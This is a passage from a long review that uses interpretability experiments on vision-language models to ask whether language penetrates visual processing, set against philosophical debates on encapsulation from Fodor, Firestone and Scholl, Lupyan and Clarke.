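To find out whether the later changes matter for the answer, the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens. From a chosen layer onwards these vectors stayed fixed while the rest of the model ran normally. They measured the model's confidence as a gap:

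gap = score for the relevant object's colour − score for the other object's colour

Freezing reduced the gap whichever layer it started from, even the last ones, and the same held for shape. Unlike steering, freezing removes changes that the model makes by itself, so it is better evidence about normal operation. But it stops every later change to the object's tokens, including any that would occur without a prompt, so it can't show that amplification in particular supports the answer. Adding concept vectors by hand comes closer to testing this. It shifted the gap much more at the relevant object's position than at the other object's, which fits the researchers' account, but it again depends on an artificial change.

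### Text that improves or impairs vision

Words before an image can also affect how well its visual tokens work for perceptual tasks. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied the value vectors of visual tokens (the ones that attention passes on) in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They used these vectors, rather than the model's answers, to find the region a phrase describes, match corresponding parts of two objects and label regions of street scenes. They then placed different texts before the image.

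| Task | Helpful text | Score with no text | With helpful text | With irrelevant text | With wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described object | A caption of the image | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | not tested |
| Matching parts of objects | The object's class | 46.1 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Labelling city streets by day | The time and place | 69.7 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Labelling highways at night | The time and place | 63.4 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

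The irrelevant text was a sentence about croissants and Earl Grey tea. Three of the gains are below one point and could easily be noise, but the gain for highways at night is nearly five points. Helpful text also did best in every row, and wrong text did worst wherever the researchers tested it. Telling the model that a night-time highway was a city street by day made its visual tokens slightly worse for labelling the scene. The New Look psychologists expected false beliefs to affect human vision in this way, whereas in the Müller-Lyer illusion even a true belief does not change how the lines look.

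It is less clear whether such changes help a model answer questions. Abhinandan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether an adult was chasing a child. When the question came before the image, patches that the logit lens had decoded as "boy" and "running" were decoded as "ahead" and "chase", but the model answered wrongly. Putting the question both before and after the image changes the visual tokens in the same way and also keeps the question close to the answer.

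Comparing this arrangement with the usual image-first order roughly measures what the altered tokens contribute, although repeating the question may itself help. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right pictures, group accuracy was 37.5% with both copies of the question and 31.8% with the image first. The two orders scored about the same on NaturalBench (35.0% and 35.1%), and the image-first order did slightly better on a set of open-ended questions. So far, this arrangement has improved answers to only some kinds of question.

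### Where perception ends in the backbone

In all these experiments, the text changed vectors that represent the image, in ways that matched the text's content. The changes occurred in the backbone, not the encoder, so they amount to cognitive penetration only if some of the backbone's processing of visual tokens counts as perception.

There is a reasonable case that some of the backbone's processing is visual. Liu and colleagues compared the projected output of LLaVA-OneVision's encoder with the best value vectors inside the backbone. The value vectors did better on all six perceptual tests, scoring 46.1 against 36.9 on matching parts of objects, for example. The ability to separate objects from their surroundings improved gradually over the early layers, peaked at layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. The backbone seems to sort the encoder's information into objects and regions, which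 is a typical job for a visual system.

If perception ends roughly where the ability to separate objects peaks, the depth at which language takes effect matters. The amplification of colour and shape appears late. If Qwen2.5-VL resembles LLaVA-OneVision, the objects are mostly separated by then, and the prompt is modifying a nearly finished result. The gains from helpful text are harder to explain as late modification, because the text improved the vectors' performance on segmentation.

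### The dispute about attention

Philosophers and psychologists disagree similarly about human attention. A person looking for a red shirt attends to red things, which can change what the person sees. Some defenders of encapsulation reply that attention only selects among results vision has already produced. Others say it changes the input. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl compare attending to an object with moving one's eyes or turning off the lights, which changes what vision receives but not how it works.

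The relevance signal is easy to describe as selection, since it could mark an object after the model has identified it. The amplification of shape is harder to describe this way. In *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know*, Lupyan (2017) accepts that spatial attention is comparable to eye movements, because attending to the left helps a person see anything there. But people can also attend to a feature or a category, which changes how they perceive that content. A prompt about shape resembles this second kind of attention, because it amplifies shapes wherever they are in the picture.

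Lupyan also describes cases in which words change what people see. In one, people can see a figure either as flat lines or as an embossed letter E. Only 22 of 50 people saw the letter without help, but about 92% of another 50 saw it when told that the figure could be a letter. In another, about 10% of people notice a trumpet in a picture made of black and white patches, and about 40% do when told that the picture shows a musical instrument. Recognising the object in such pictures also helped people judge whether two of them were identical, and it was associated with differences in early brain responses. These findings are harder to explain as changes only in what people are willing to report. The hints might only change where people look, but Lupyan considers attention one of the mechanisms by which knowledge affects perception, so he thinks it makes no sense to exclude its effects as a confound.

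In *Attention and Encapsulation*, Quilty-Dunn accepts that attention may operate deep inside the visual system but still defends encapsulation, because encapsulation concerns which information a process can use. When someone wants to find a red shirt, attention can use that wish to boost signals from red things. This affects the processes that compute colour, but they do not use the wish themselves.

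This defence works less well for a transformer, because attention there is a different operation. When a visual token attends to the word "red", it takes in content from the prompt rather than only receiving a boost. Image patches exchange information with one another through the same step in the same layer, so treating that step as an intermediary separate from visual processing would exclude much of the backbone's visual processing as well.

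Quilty-Dunn has a possible answer. In comments published with Quilty-Dunn's paper, the philosopher E. J. Green described a case in which thought reliably causes perception to form its own representations with the same content as a person's beliefs. Quilty-Dunn replied that perception would still be encapsulated, because it would be using its own copies and not the originals. The vector that a visual token takes from a word is arguably such a copy. But as Green pointed out, encapsulation would then not stop perception from representing and computing with the contents of a person's beliefs. Visual tokens in a backbone can take such copies from every earlier word, so calling them encapsulated would tell us very little.

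### Encapsulated subsystems

Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, argues that thought could penetrate vision even if every part of vision were encapsulated. Fodor never meant that the whole of vision was one module. If vision is a hierarchy of modules, each with its own fixed database and each passing its output to the next, beliefs could alter a representation after it leaves one module and before it reaches the next. This would change the later module's input, but not the stored information it uses to interpret that input.

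Clarke's main example is mental imagery. In an experiment by James Brockmole and colleagues, people briefly saw 12 dots in a grid of 25 positions and then, after a delay, 12 dots in other positions. They had to find the one position that had stayed empty. When the delay was 1.5 to 5 seconds, people who imagined the first dots as still present did almost as well as if they had seen all 24 at once. The imagined dots seem to have combined with the visible ones. Clarke thinks this happens in a store between mid-level and high-level vision, and that modularity explains why the image enters only there. Attention may act at the same point, since people can direct it only to a limited range of features, which correspond to what mid-level vision produces.

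A vision encoder followed by a backbone largely fits this picture. Language can modify the encoder's output only after the encoder has finished, so penetration at that stage would leave the encoder encapsulated.

The early layers of the backbone are different. Clarke says that the proposal would be threatened if thought could influence vision at arbitrary points, or if perceptual computations themselves relied on central states. In a text-first prompt, visual tokens can receive information from the text at every layer of the backbone. The effects that Song and colleagues measured also become visible in the middle and later layers, well after the encoder's output enters. Nothing here suggests that the influence of language is confined to a junction.

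Treating each layer as a module, with its weights as the database and the text vectors as part of its input, doesn't save the proposal, because every layer of every transformer would then be encapsulated, including the layers that do the model's reasoning. Encapsulation would no longer distinguish perception from thought, which is one of the main things Fodor wanted it to do. Clarke's argument is therefore a good defence of the encoder as an input system, but it doesn't extend to the backbone.

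### How widely the results apply

The evidence for the relevance signal and amplification comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and mostly from flat coloured shapes on a grid. Song and colleagues measured amplification only for colour and shape. Their photographs were also easy, because they had removed cluttered and ambiguous scenes. In a crowded photograph, where objects overlap and share patches, it might be much harder for the backbone to mark one object and leave its neighbours unchanged.

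The order of text and image is a larger limitation, since many applications put the image first. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that three models scored 6 to 26 percentage points higher on three benchmarks when the image came first. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 62.1% with the image first and 45.3% with the question first on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning. On the simpler tasks that Song and colleagues used, the same model answered 89–99% of questions correctly with the prompt first. Their results therefore come from easy questions, presented in an order that lowers the model's accuracy on harder ones.

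Some applications routinely use this order. Abhinandan and colleagues point out that software agents often receive their task before any images. An agent booking a flight, for instance, may read the instruction once and then process a long series of screenshots. The instruction can then influence the visual tokens of every screenshot.

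## Tests in which words and image disagree

### Changed seeing or changed judgment

In 1965 the psychologists Delk and Fillenbaum reported that people described orange cut-outs of typically red things, such as apples, as redder than neutral shapes of the same orange. Knowing that apples are red may have changed how the cut-outs looked. Or it may have changed only what people said, because someone unsure of a shade can guess from what they know about the object. Only a change in how the cut-outs looked would be cognitive penetration, and we can't tell from the descriptions alone whether that happened.

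In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) defend the view that vision is encapsulated and hold that many supposed effects of cognition on perception are effects on judgment. They were arguing against a strong trend. In *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, Firestone (2019) quotes a 2014 article in which Petra Vetter and Albert Newen declared that nobody could any longer justify belief in encapsulated visual processes.

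On the other side, *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* points to cues that make people objectively better at perceiving something, not just more inclined to report it. Lupyan also gives an example from outside vision, in which people who believed they had received a painkiller felt less pain from an electric shock, and their heart rate fell too. A drug that blocks the body's own opioids cancelled both effects. The belief worked through the opioids, so discovering their role does not show that the belief had no influence. Lupyan thinks attention plays the same part in perception.

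In *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*, Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024) accept that experience and judgment are hard to separate in the laboratory, because a person who reports the length of a line has to judge it first. They therefore favour measures that people cannot easily bias, such as accuracy in telling two stimuli apart, pupil responses, or activity in early sensory areas of the brain. They conclude that many of the senses are penetrable, but not all. They also warn that the answer depends on how broadly one defines perception. If it includes attention to features and the recognition of objects, many apparent cases of penetration count as events within perception.

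By itself, a model's answer is no better evidence than a person's report. But researchers can read and replace the vectors between the picture and the answer. If a picture of a blue banana stays the same while a change of wording turns the answer from "blue" to "yellow", the cause must lie after the encoder, provided the encoder is a standard one.

That leaves two explanations. The visual tokens may lose their evidence of blue inside the backbone because of what the language model has learned about bananas. Or they may keep it, and the backbone may answer "yellow" anyway. Researchers call the second process arbitration, because the model has both the visual evidence and the learned association and settles on one. If faulty arbitration causes the errors, the model should carry about as much evidence of blue when it answers wrongly as when it answers correctly.

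### A marker on a line

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, borrowed a method from research on the human senses. The experimenter provides two cues to the same quantity, lets them disagree slightly, and infers from the answers how much each cue influenced them. Their picture showed a red marker on a line running from 0 to 1, and a sentence stated the marker's position. They made the marker harder to locate by blurring it, and made the sentence vaguer by replacing the exact position with a range of up to half the length of the line. On trials where the cues conflicted, they differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

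An ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of both cues, gives more weight to the more reliable one. Let *σᵥ* be the typical error of an estimate from the image alone, and *σₜ* that of an estimate from the text alone. The ideal weight on the image is

*w* = *σₜ*² / (*σᵥ*² + *σₜ*²)

and the text gets the rest, 1 − *w*. Suppose the picture puts the marker at 0.60, the sentence puts it at 0.50, and the typical error of the text is 0.10.

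| Typical error of the image | Ideal weight on the image | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Xie and Alanwar measured each model's errors with one cue at a time and calculated the ideal weights for 36 combinations of blur and vagueness. The slope of the model's actual weights against these ideal weights shows how strongly it responds to reliability. If the ideal weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the model's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the slope is 0.5, or 50% of the ideal.

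The formula treats the middle of a stated range as the most likely position, but a phrase such as "between 0.4 and 0.6" does not imply this. The researchers therefore also used a stricter ideal, which treats all positions in the range as equally likely and rules out any outside it.

| Model | Slope against the formula | Slope against the stricter ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
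| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but their weights rose only 11% to 82% as steeply as the stricter ideal's. Between 39% and 78% of answers repeated the exact midpoint of the range stated in the text. An average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often means that the model copied the text on most trials and read the picture on the others. An answer between the two cues might come from a change in how the model represented the marker's position, but an exact copy of the text can be explained without one.

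The models could also rely too much on the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70 when the marker was sharp, even when the sentence stated the exact value. But when the researchers removed the ruler from the picture, five models almost ignored the image.

Even a perfect match with the ideal would not show penetration. A person who reads a ruler in poor light and also has a friend's estimate should combine the two in this way even if the estimate doesn't change how the ruler looks.

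### Purple bananas and green stop signs

Xie and Alanwar's second experiment is closer to the one with orange apples. They recoloured objects in COCO photographs, making bananas purple and stop signs green, and drew a box around each object. The question was either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?"

Naming the object lowered the probability that a model would report the colour in the picture by 0.04 to 0.09, and the drop was statistically clear in five of the six models. For things without a typical colour, such as cars and umbrellas, naming either made no difference or raised the probability by up to 0.09, so the drop is not a general effect of naming. The models still reported the altered colour on 64% to 79% of clean images.

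Naming mattered more as the researchers faded the colour in the photographs. In five models, the relative drop grew from 6–12% on clean images to 10–36% at the fourth of six levels of fading. A sensible reasoner would also rely more on expectation when the evidence is weaker. The researchers could not tell whether the shift was the right size, because their prediction of the ideal answer failed a check on objects without a typical colour.

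Fodor's conditions exclude tests on a poor signal, so the results on clean images matter most, and there the effect of the conflicting words is small. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, this effect must arise where the model processes the question and forms its answer. Someone who saw only the answers could easily mistake it for cognitive penetration.

### Illusions and ambiguous figures

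The Müller-Lyer illusion counts as evidence of encapsulation in people because they still see the lines as unequal after learning that they are equal. The test is harder to apply to a model because famous illusions are widely explained in text. A model that calls the two lines equal may be repeating what its backbone learned about the figure, in which case its answer is little evidence of how the encoder represents the lines.

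*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on altered versions of classic illusions, some of which reverse the correct answer. Many models gave the same answer as they did for the originals. High scores on the standard figures can therefore come from memory, so a model that seems immune to an illusion may not have compared the lines.

Networks without a language model can also be susceptible to illusions. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews earlier work in which convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, often made the same errors as people on illusions of shape and colour. This fits the idea that some illusions come from assumptions within the visual system and do not depend on general knowledge. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues in which larger vision-language models tended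 to be more susceptible to illusions than smaller ones.

Ambiguous figures, such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, avoid one of these problems because both answers fit the pixels. Panagopoulou and colleagues tested twelve models on 29 such pictures and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reading. Most models were clearly biased toward one. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on this bias, while changing the wording of the prompt or the labels had more. Some models trained on the same images and captions, but with different language models, had almost opposite biases for certain figures. The language model therefore seems to contribute a good deal to the choice.

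This is weaker evidence of penetration than it looks. The prompts were phrases such as "A photo of" and "I see a", which don't suggest either reading, unlike the hint about a musical instrument that helped people find the trumpet in Lupyan's example. Penetration would require the shifts to be connected to what the words are about, and no such connection is obvious. Averaged over all the models, the new prompts moved the preference for each type of figure by less than seven percentage points, so the wording did not push the models strongly in one direction. The scoring method adds further doubt, because a model may assign "duck" a higher probability than "rabbit" for reasons unrelated to the drawing.

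Changing the picture can help models find content that is hard to see. *SemVink* (2025) describes images with hidden content that people can find by viewing them as if from farther away. The models missed this content at full size, when their attention went mostly to background detail, but found it after the researchers shrank the images. Like cropping, shrinking changes only the encoder's input, so it is not a case of penetration. A closer match to the human test would be to tell a model the truth about an unfamiliar illusion, then examine its visual tokens as well as its answer.

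### Where knowledge and image compete

Researchers can also use recoloured objects to follow a conflict through the layers of the backbone. For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made 575 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and 877 of objects whose relative sizes were reversed, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked three models either about the pictured object ("What color is this strawberry?") or about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). Researchers call a model's stored association between strawberries and red a prior.

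| Model | "This", recoloured picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 83% | 85% | 43% |

The models answered questions about the pictured object well, but the picture often led them to answer the general question wrongly. The picture interfered with their use of general knowledge, which is the reverse of penetration.

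Golovanevsky and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last position in the prompt, where the answer begins. When LLaVA-NeXT was asked a general question alongside a recoloured picture, the object's usual colour became more probable in the middle to late layers, but the pictured colour overtook it in the final layers. When the question was about the pictured object, the pictured colour was ahead by the middle layers and rarely fell behind again.

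The researchers also took the average difference between the vectors at the last position under the two questions and added it at that position. On average, this switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the model's prior to what the picture showed. Under causal masking, the visual tokens cannot draw on the last position, so the intervention changed the answers without changing those tokens.

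In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in five models. They ran each model on the same recoloured picture with both kinds of question, then copied the output of one component at a time, at the last position, from one run into the other. Most of the effect came from 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads (the units that each carry out attention separately within a layer), mostly in the second half of the backbone. Some of these heads controlled where information came from, and others wrote the colour word more or less directly into the answer.

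When the researchers switched off this small group of heads, 68% to 96% of answers to the general question changed from the usual colour to the pictured one. Only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the pictured object changed. The models thus answer from the picture by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge instead.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the prior's influence appears before the picture's, while Lietzow and colleagues found the reverse. These findings may be compatible, because the methods measure different things. The logit lens shows which word a vector would produce if the model stopped at that layer, whereas copying outputs shows which information can already change the final answer. Lietzow and colleagues also kept only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which excluded cases where the picture made it answer the general question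 wrongly. Both groups place the competition between prior and picture in the middle or later layers of the backbone, long after the encoder has finished.

In the experiment by Lietzow and colleagues, the usual colour was the correct answer to the general question. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the case in which the usual colour is wrong, as when a model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in the picture. Depending on the model, the pictured colour beat the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases, and took the lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the backbone.

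Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether the visual evidence was missing when a model failed. They measured how far the model's internal vectors for the blue banana differed from those for a yellow one. The difference was about the same size before correct and incorrect answers, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. Linear probes read the pictured colour from early layers equally well in both cases. The strength of the encoding predicted individual answers barely better than chance.

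The researchers also replaced all the vectors at a layer near the crossover with those from a run on the yellow banana. This changed between 60% and 84% of answers to the usual colour, as expected, since the swap amounts to substituting a different picture halfway through. Replacing only the visual tokens did nearly as much in most models, while replacing only the text tokens did almost nothing. The evidence of colour was therefore still mainly in the visual tokens at that depth.

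Such evidence can even survive to the last layer. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, on which three models scored close to zero. They trained a separate network to redraw images from the visual tokens of the backbone's last layer. This network learned only from ordinary photographs, so nothing in its training would lead it to add or remove a leg. Human judges found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn animals. So whatever the models had learned about animals' usual leg counts had not erased the altered count from their visual tokens.

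### Errors despite encoded evidence

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a similar failure occurs with ordinary pictures, which rarely show blue bananas or five-legged horses. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, most of which showed many objects. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the visual tokens in the backbone carried the evidence for the right answer.

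Their probe turns the logit lens's word rankings into scores. For example, a visual token on a yellow car scores 0.9 if "yellow" ranks above nine of ten rival colours. The researchers combine the tokens' scores into one number per layer. From these numbers, a logistic regression trained on labelled objects predicts whether the evidence for yellow is present.

A second probe checks whether the model has located the car, and the evidence counts as encoded only if both probes succeed. The best version of the second probe used the attention between the object's name and the image. Together, the two probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

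Because the probes make mistakes, the researchers also worked out limits on the true figure. Let *μ* be the share of errors for which the evidence really was encoded, and let *M* be 1 if the probes find evidence and 0 if they don't. All the probabilities here are for pictures that the model got wrong. The probes must come up empty at least in those cases where the evidence is absent and they correctly find none:

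P(*M* = 0) ≥ (1 − *μ*) × P(*M* = 0, given that the evidence is absent)

Nobody can measure the last term directly, because nobody knows in which cases the evidence is absent. The researchers therefore add noise to the object and record how often the probes then find nothing, P(*M*₋ = 0). They assume that this happens no more often than it would if the evidence were truly absent. Substituting it and rearranging gives a lower bound:

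*μ* ≥ 1 − P(*M* = 0) / P(*M*₋ = 0)

In LLaVA, the probes found no evidence for 15.6% of the errors. The published lower bound of 0.775 implies that this share rose to about 69.3% with noise, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.693 = 0.775. A similar argument gives an upper bound from pictures in which the object stands out against blurred surroundings. The blurring helped the probes only slightly, so the upper bound is not very informative.

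Veikherman and colleagues estimate that LLaVA had encoded the evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. They tested this diagnosis by increasing the attention from text tokens to the relevant object. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but most errors remained even where the evidence was encoded. The method also requires someone to mark the object first.

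These figures measure evidence in the visual tokens inside the backbone, so they include any visual processing the backbone does. The backbone can also fail to use information the encoder has extracted. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues found this for information in the encoder's intermediate layers.

An error of this kind need not involve prior knowledge. A model might report the colour of the van beside the car because it selected the wrong evidence, not because it relied on expectation over the image. The estimates also cover only three object attributes in two models of about 7 billion weights, and errors in counting or judging distance could divide quite differently.

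### Arbitration and encapsulation

In Fodor's account, central systems resolve conflicts between words and image, so a model that encodes a banana as blue but answers "yellow" has made its mistake after perception. This mistake is consistent with an encapsulated encoder. Firestone and Scholl similarly argue that many experiments on people show changes in judgment rather than perception.

Training seems to determine which source a model follows. Li and colleagues gave six models the same unusual facts either as pictures or as sentences, and told them either to rely on this evidence or to ignore it. When told to ignore it, the models did so about 69% of the time for both pictures and sentences. When told to rely on it, they followed sentences 73.9% of the time but pictures only 45.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on one type of conflict more than tripled their overall success at following both instructions,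 and much of the improvement carried over to other types.

However, models can also follow the image instead of the words. Xie and Alanwar also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a network that controls a simulated robot from camera images and a written instruction. When they replaced the instruction with a different one, the network carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in scenes where only the instruction identified the task, but 0% to 1% of the time in scenes where the layout had always identified the task during training.

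The experiments on arbitration do not contradict the effects of text-first prompts that Song and colleagues found, because a test with the image first cannot show whether the question would have changed the visual tokens. The experiments do show that knowledge stored in the backbone's weights mostly does not remove conflicting evidence about colours and leg counts.

A visual token can preserve evidence from the image and also carry prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that some image tokens, when decoded into words, support the answer that the model's training prior favours. Masking these tokens reduced errors in which the model followed the prior, so part of the bias towards that answer came from the visual tokens themselves.

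They could have acquired this content in at least two ways. The encoder may have learned the association during training, which would be diachronic influence at most, or the backbone may have added it while processing the image. In the second case, stored knowledge would have changed the representation of the picture before arbitration began. If the early layers of the backbone belong to the visual system, that change would be a form of cognitive penetration, and it would occur even when no text comes before the image.

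## Vision encoders rebuilt to take text

Several research groups have given vision encoders the text input that standard ones lack. These systems let researchers test encapsulation by comparing the same encoder with and without access to language, which nobody can do with a human visual system.

### Questions that adjust a convolutional network

*Modulating early visual processing by language* (de Vries, Strub and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to feed text into a vision encoder. At the time, systems for answering questions about pictures usually took features from an already trained ResNet, encoded the question separately and combined the two near the end. One reason was that retraining the whole image network on a few hundred thousand examples often led to overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does worse on new ones. The other was a common view that words relate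 only to high-level visual concepts. The researchers doubted this view, citing experiments in which hearing a word changed early brain responses to a picture.

A convolutional network produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at every location in the image. ResNet rescales each map by a step called batch normalisation:

output = *γ* × (*F* − mean) / (standard deviation) + *β*

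Here *F* is the map's value at one location, and *γ* and *β* are two learned numbers that apply to the whole map. The researchers froze the ResNet and trained small networks to predict a change in both numbers from the question:

new *γ* = *γ* + Δ*γ*(question), new *β* = *β* + Δ*β*(question)

This method is called conditional batch normalisation. Throughout the network, a question about colour could strengthen the maps that respond to colour and switch off others. The numbers the method adjusts make up less than 1% of the ResNet's parameters. Because each pair applies to a whole map, the question can change how much each feature counts but cannot directly pick out a location. This makes the method similar to the attention to features that Lupyan describes in people.

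Accuracy on a standard question-answering test rose from 58.05% to 60.82%. When *γ* and *β* were trained but did not vary with the question, accuracy reached 58.98%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the question. A second test used yes/no questions about one object in a picture. A system that received only the object's category and position got 21.5% of answers wrong. Adding ordinary ResNet features of the object raised the error rate to 22.6%, while adding features adjusted by the question lowered it to 19.5%.

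Despite the paper's title, most of the benefit came from late processing. Accuracy on validation questions was 56.12% with no adjustment, 57.68% when the question adjusted only the last of ResNet's four stages, 58.29% with the last two and 58.56% with all four. The researchers recommend adjusting every stage, but the first two added only about a quarter of a percentage point.

They also found that the adjusted image features clustered by type of answer (yes/no, number or other). This is weak evidence of better vision, because a question that begins "How many" already indicates that the answer is a number. The clusters may show only that information about the question had entered the image features.

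### Question-aware transformers

In 2024, Ganz and colleagues fed the question about an image into a vision transformer, and Abramovich and colleagues did the same to read dense documents. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *TabFlash*, applied the idea to pictures of tables, where a question often concerns only a few cells. At selected layers, their encoder places the question's vectors alongside the patch vectors so that patches can attend to words. It then passes on only the patch vectors.

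The choice of layers mattered a great deal. These are the results for the smaller of their two models, which has a 24-layer encoder:

| Layers that receive the question | Average score on seven table tests |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 43.4 |
| First 8 | 44.8 |
| Middle 8 | 48.0 |
| Last 8 | 48.8 |
| Every fourth layer | 49.0 |
| Six layers, closer together towards the end | 50.3 |

The model they started from averaged 43.0, so giving the question to every layer barely helped. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which process fine detail and are easily disrupted. Later layers are more stable and can take in the extra information. These results suggest that if part of an encoder should stay closed to language, it is the early layers.

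### Text inside a frozen encoder

SteerViT, the system that Ruthardt and colleagues built, is the most thorough of these experiments. It starts from a frozen DINOv2 encoder with 12 layers. A separate frozen network turns the prompt into word vectors. In every second layer of the encoder, a new cross-attention step lets each image patch draw on those words:

*Z*(next) = *Z* + tanh(*α*) × *A*(*Z*, *T*)

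*Z* stands for the patch vectors and *T* for the word vectors. *A* is cross-attention, with queries from the patches and keys and values from the words. Each new step has its own gate *α*, a single learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the network is at first identical to DINOv2. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so training can still change the gate and gradually let the text affect the patch vectors. The additions contain 21 million weights, compared with 86 million in DINOv2.

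The researchers trained the system to predict which patches of an image showed an object described in text, using 162,000 images and 2.28 million image–text pairs. Training it only to point at the object's centre worked almost as well for retrieval but damaged the encoder's general features much more, probably because the system then learns where an object is but not what it looks like.

The main test was the retrieval task that Balaji and colleagues also used, with small objects edited into photographs. The query picture and all the candidates go through the encoder with the same prompt, such as "the small yellow rubber duck". Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. DINOv2 found a picture with the right object 43.7% of the time, because it mostly matched kitchens with similar kitchens. SteerViT found one 96.0% of the time. On a harder test with unedited photographs, SteerViT succeeded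 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a system built for the task.

The prompt also changed which patches contributed most to the encoder's summary of an image. In collages of four photographs, DINOv2's attention went mainly to prominent things such as a pony and an aeroplane. With the prompt "person", SteerViT's attention went to a barely visible person in one corner.

This is cognitive penetration in a fairly strict sense, because the words change the vectors for a clear, unaltered picture in a way that fits what the words mean. One could still call the model a single system with two kinds of input, as defenders of Fodor do with the McGurk effect, but that description is less natural here because setting the gates to zero restores DINOv2 exactly. DINOv2 is an identifiable visual system that works without language, and the prompt alters its processing.

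### How much of the gain needs an open encoder

Ruthardt and colleagues also tried combining text and image after encoding, by adding the prompt's vector to each image vector from CLIP and SigLIP. Retrieval improved by 0.02%, and they concluded that combining the two this late cannot steer the result.

This control is weaker than it looks because the query picture and every candidate receive the same added vector, so the differences between them stay the same and their ranking can hardly change. When the researchers instead trained cross-attention placed after DINOv2's last layer, retrieval reached 93.3%. The table compares the designs on three kinds of task.

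| Design, all based on DINOv2 | Finding a small object | Recognising an individual object from a detailed description | Fine-grained classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 43.7 | 29.6 | 89.0 |
| Text after the last layer | 93.3 | 36.6 | 91.8 |
| SteerViT | 96.0 | 58.1 | 87.7 |
| SteerViT without the gate | 94.6 | 47.1 | 83.5 |

Selecting from the finished output of a closed encoder is therefore nearly enough to find a bowl of apples in a kitchen. Access to the text during encoding matters much more in the second task, which requires telling one particular mug from other mugs. With detailed descriptions, SteerViT scored 58.1, against 36.6 when the text was added after encoding. The encoder may discard some of the relevant details before its last layer unless the text marks them as important. Using the text repeatedly during encoding may also just work better than adding it late. The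 description also supplies some of the information needed to recognise the mug, since it lists what sets the mug apart.

With only the word "mug" as a prompt, SteerViT scored 27.9, slightly below DINOv2 with no text. A general prompt seems to make the encoder leave out the details that distinguish one mug from another. Balaji and colleagues' connector, which works on the output of a frozen encoder, scored 36.3 with similarly general prompts. Their encoder was a newer version of SigLIP, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives no reason to build text into the encoder when the prompt is general.

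The case for giving text early access to the encoder is stronger when the encoder's output is less organised by meaning. With MAE, which learned by filling in missing patches, SteerViT's method reached 74.9% on the retrieval task, compared with 41.0% for trained cross-attention after the last layer. Even when text can enter the encoder early, much of the change can happen late. In the DINOv2 version, the image's summary vector stayed close to the original until the last few layers, then diverged sharply.

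Even when the encoder stays closed to text, language can also help with pictures that are hard to make out. Mooney images are photographs of objects reduced to pure black and white, and many are unrecognisable at first. In one example, 25% of people could name a piece of cheese without help, and 60% could after being told it was a foodstuff. Gopal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effects of Language on Visual Perception with Deep Learning*, compared people with 76 networks on such images. The 53 networks trained only on pictures and the 22 CLIP models all did worse than people. InstructBLIP, given the same prompts as the human participants, did better than people and made errors on largely the same images.

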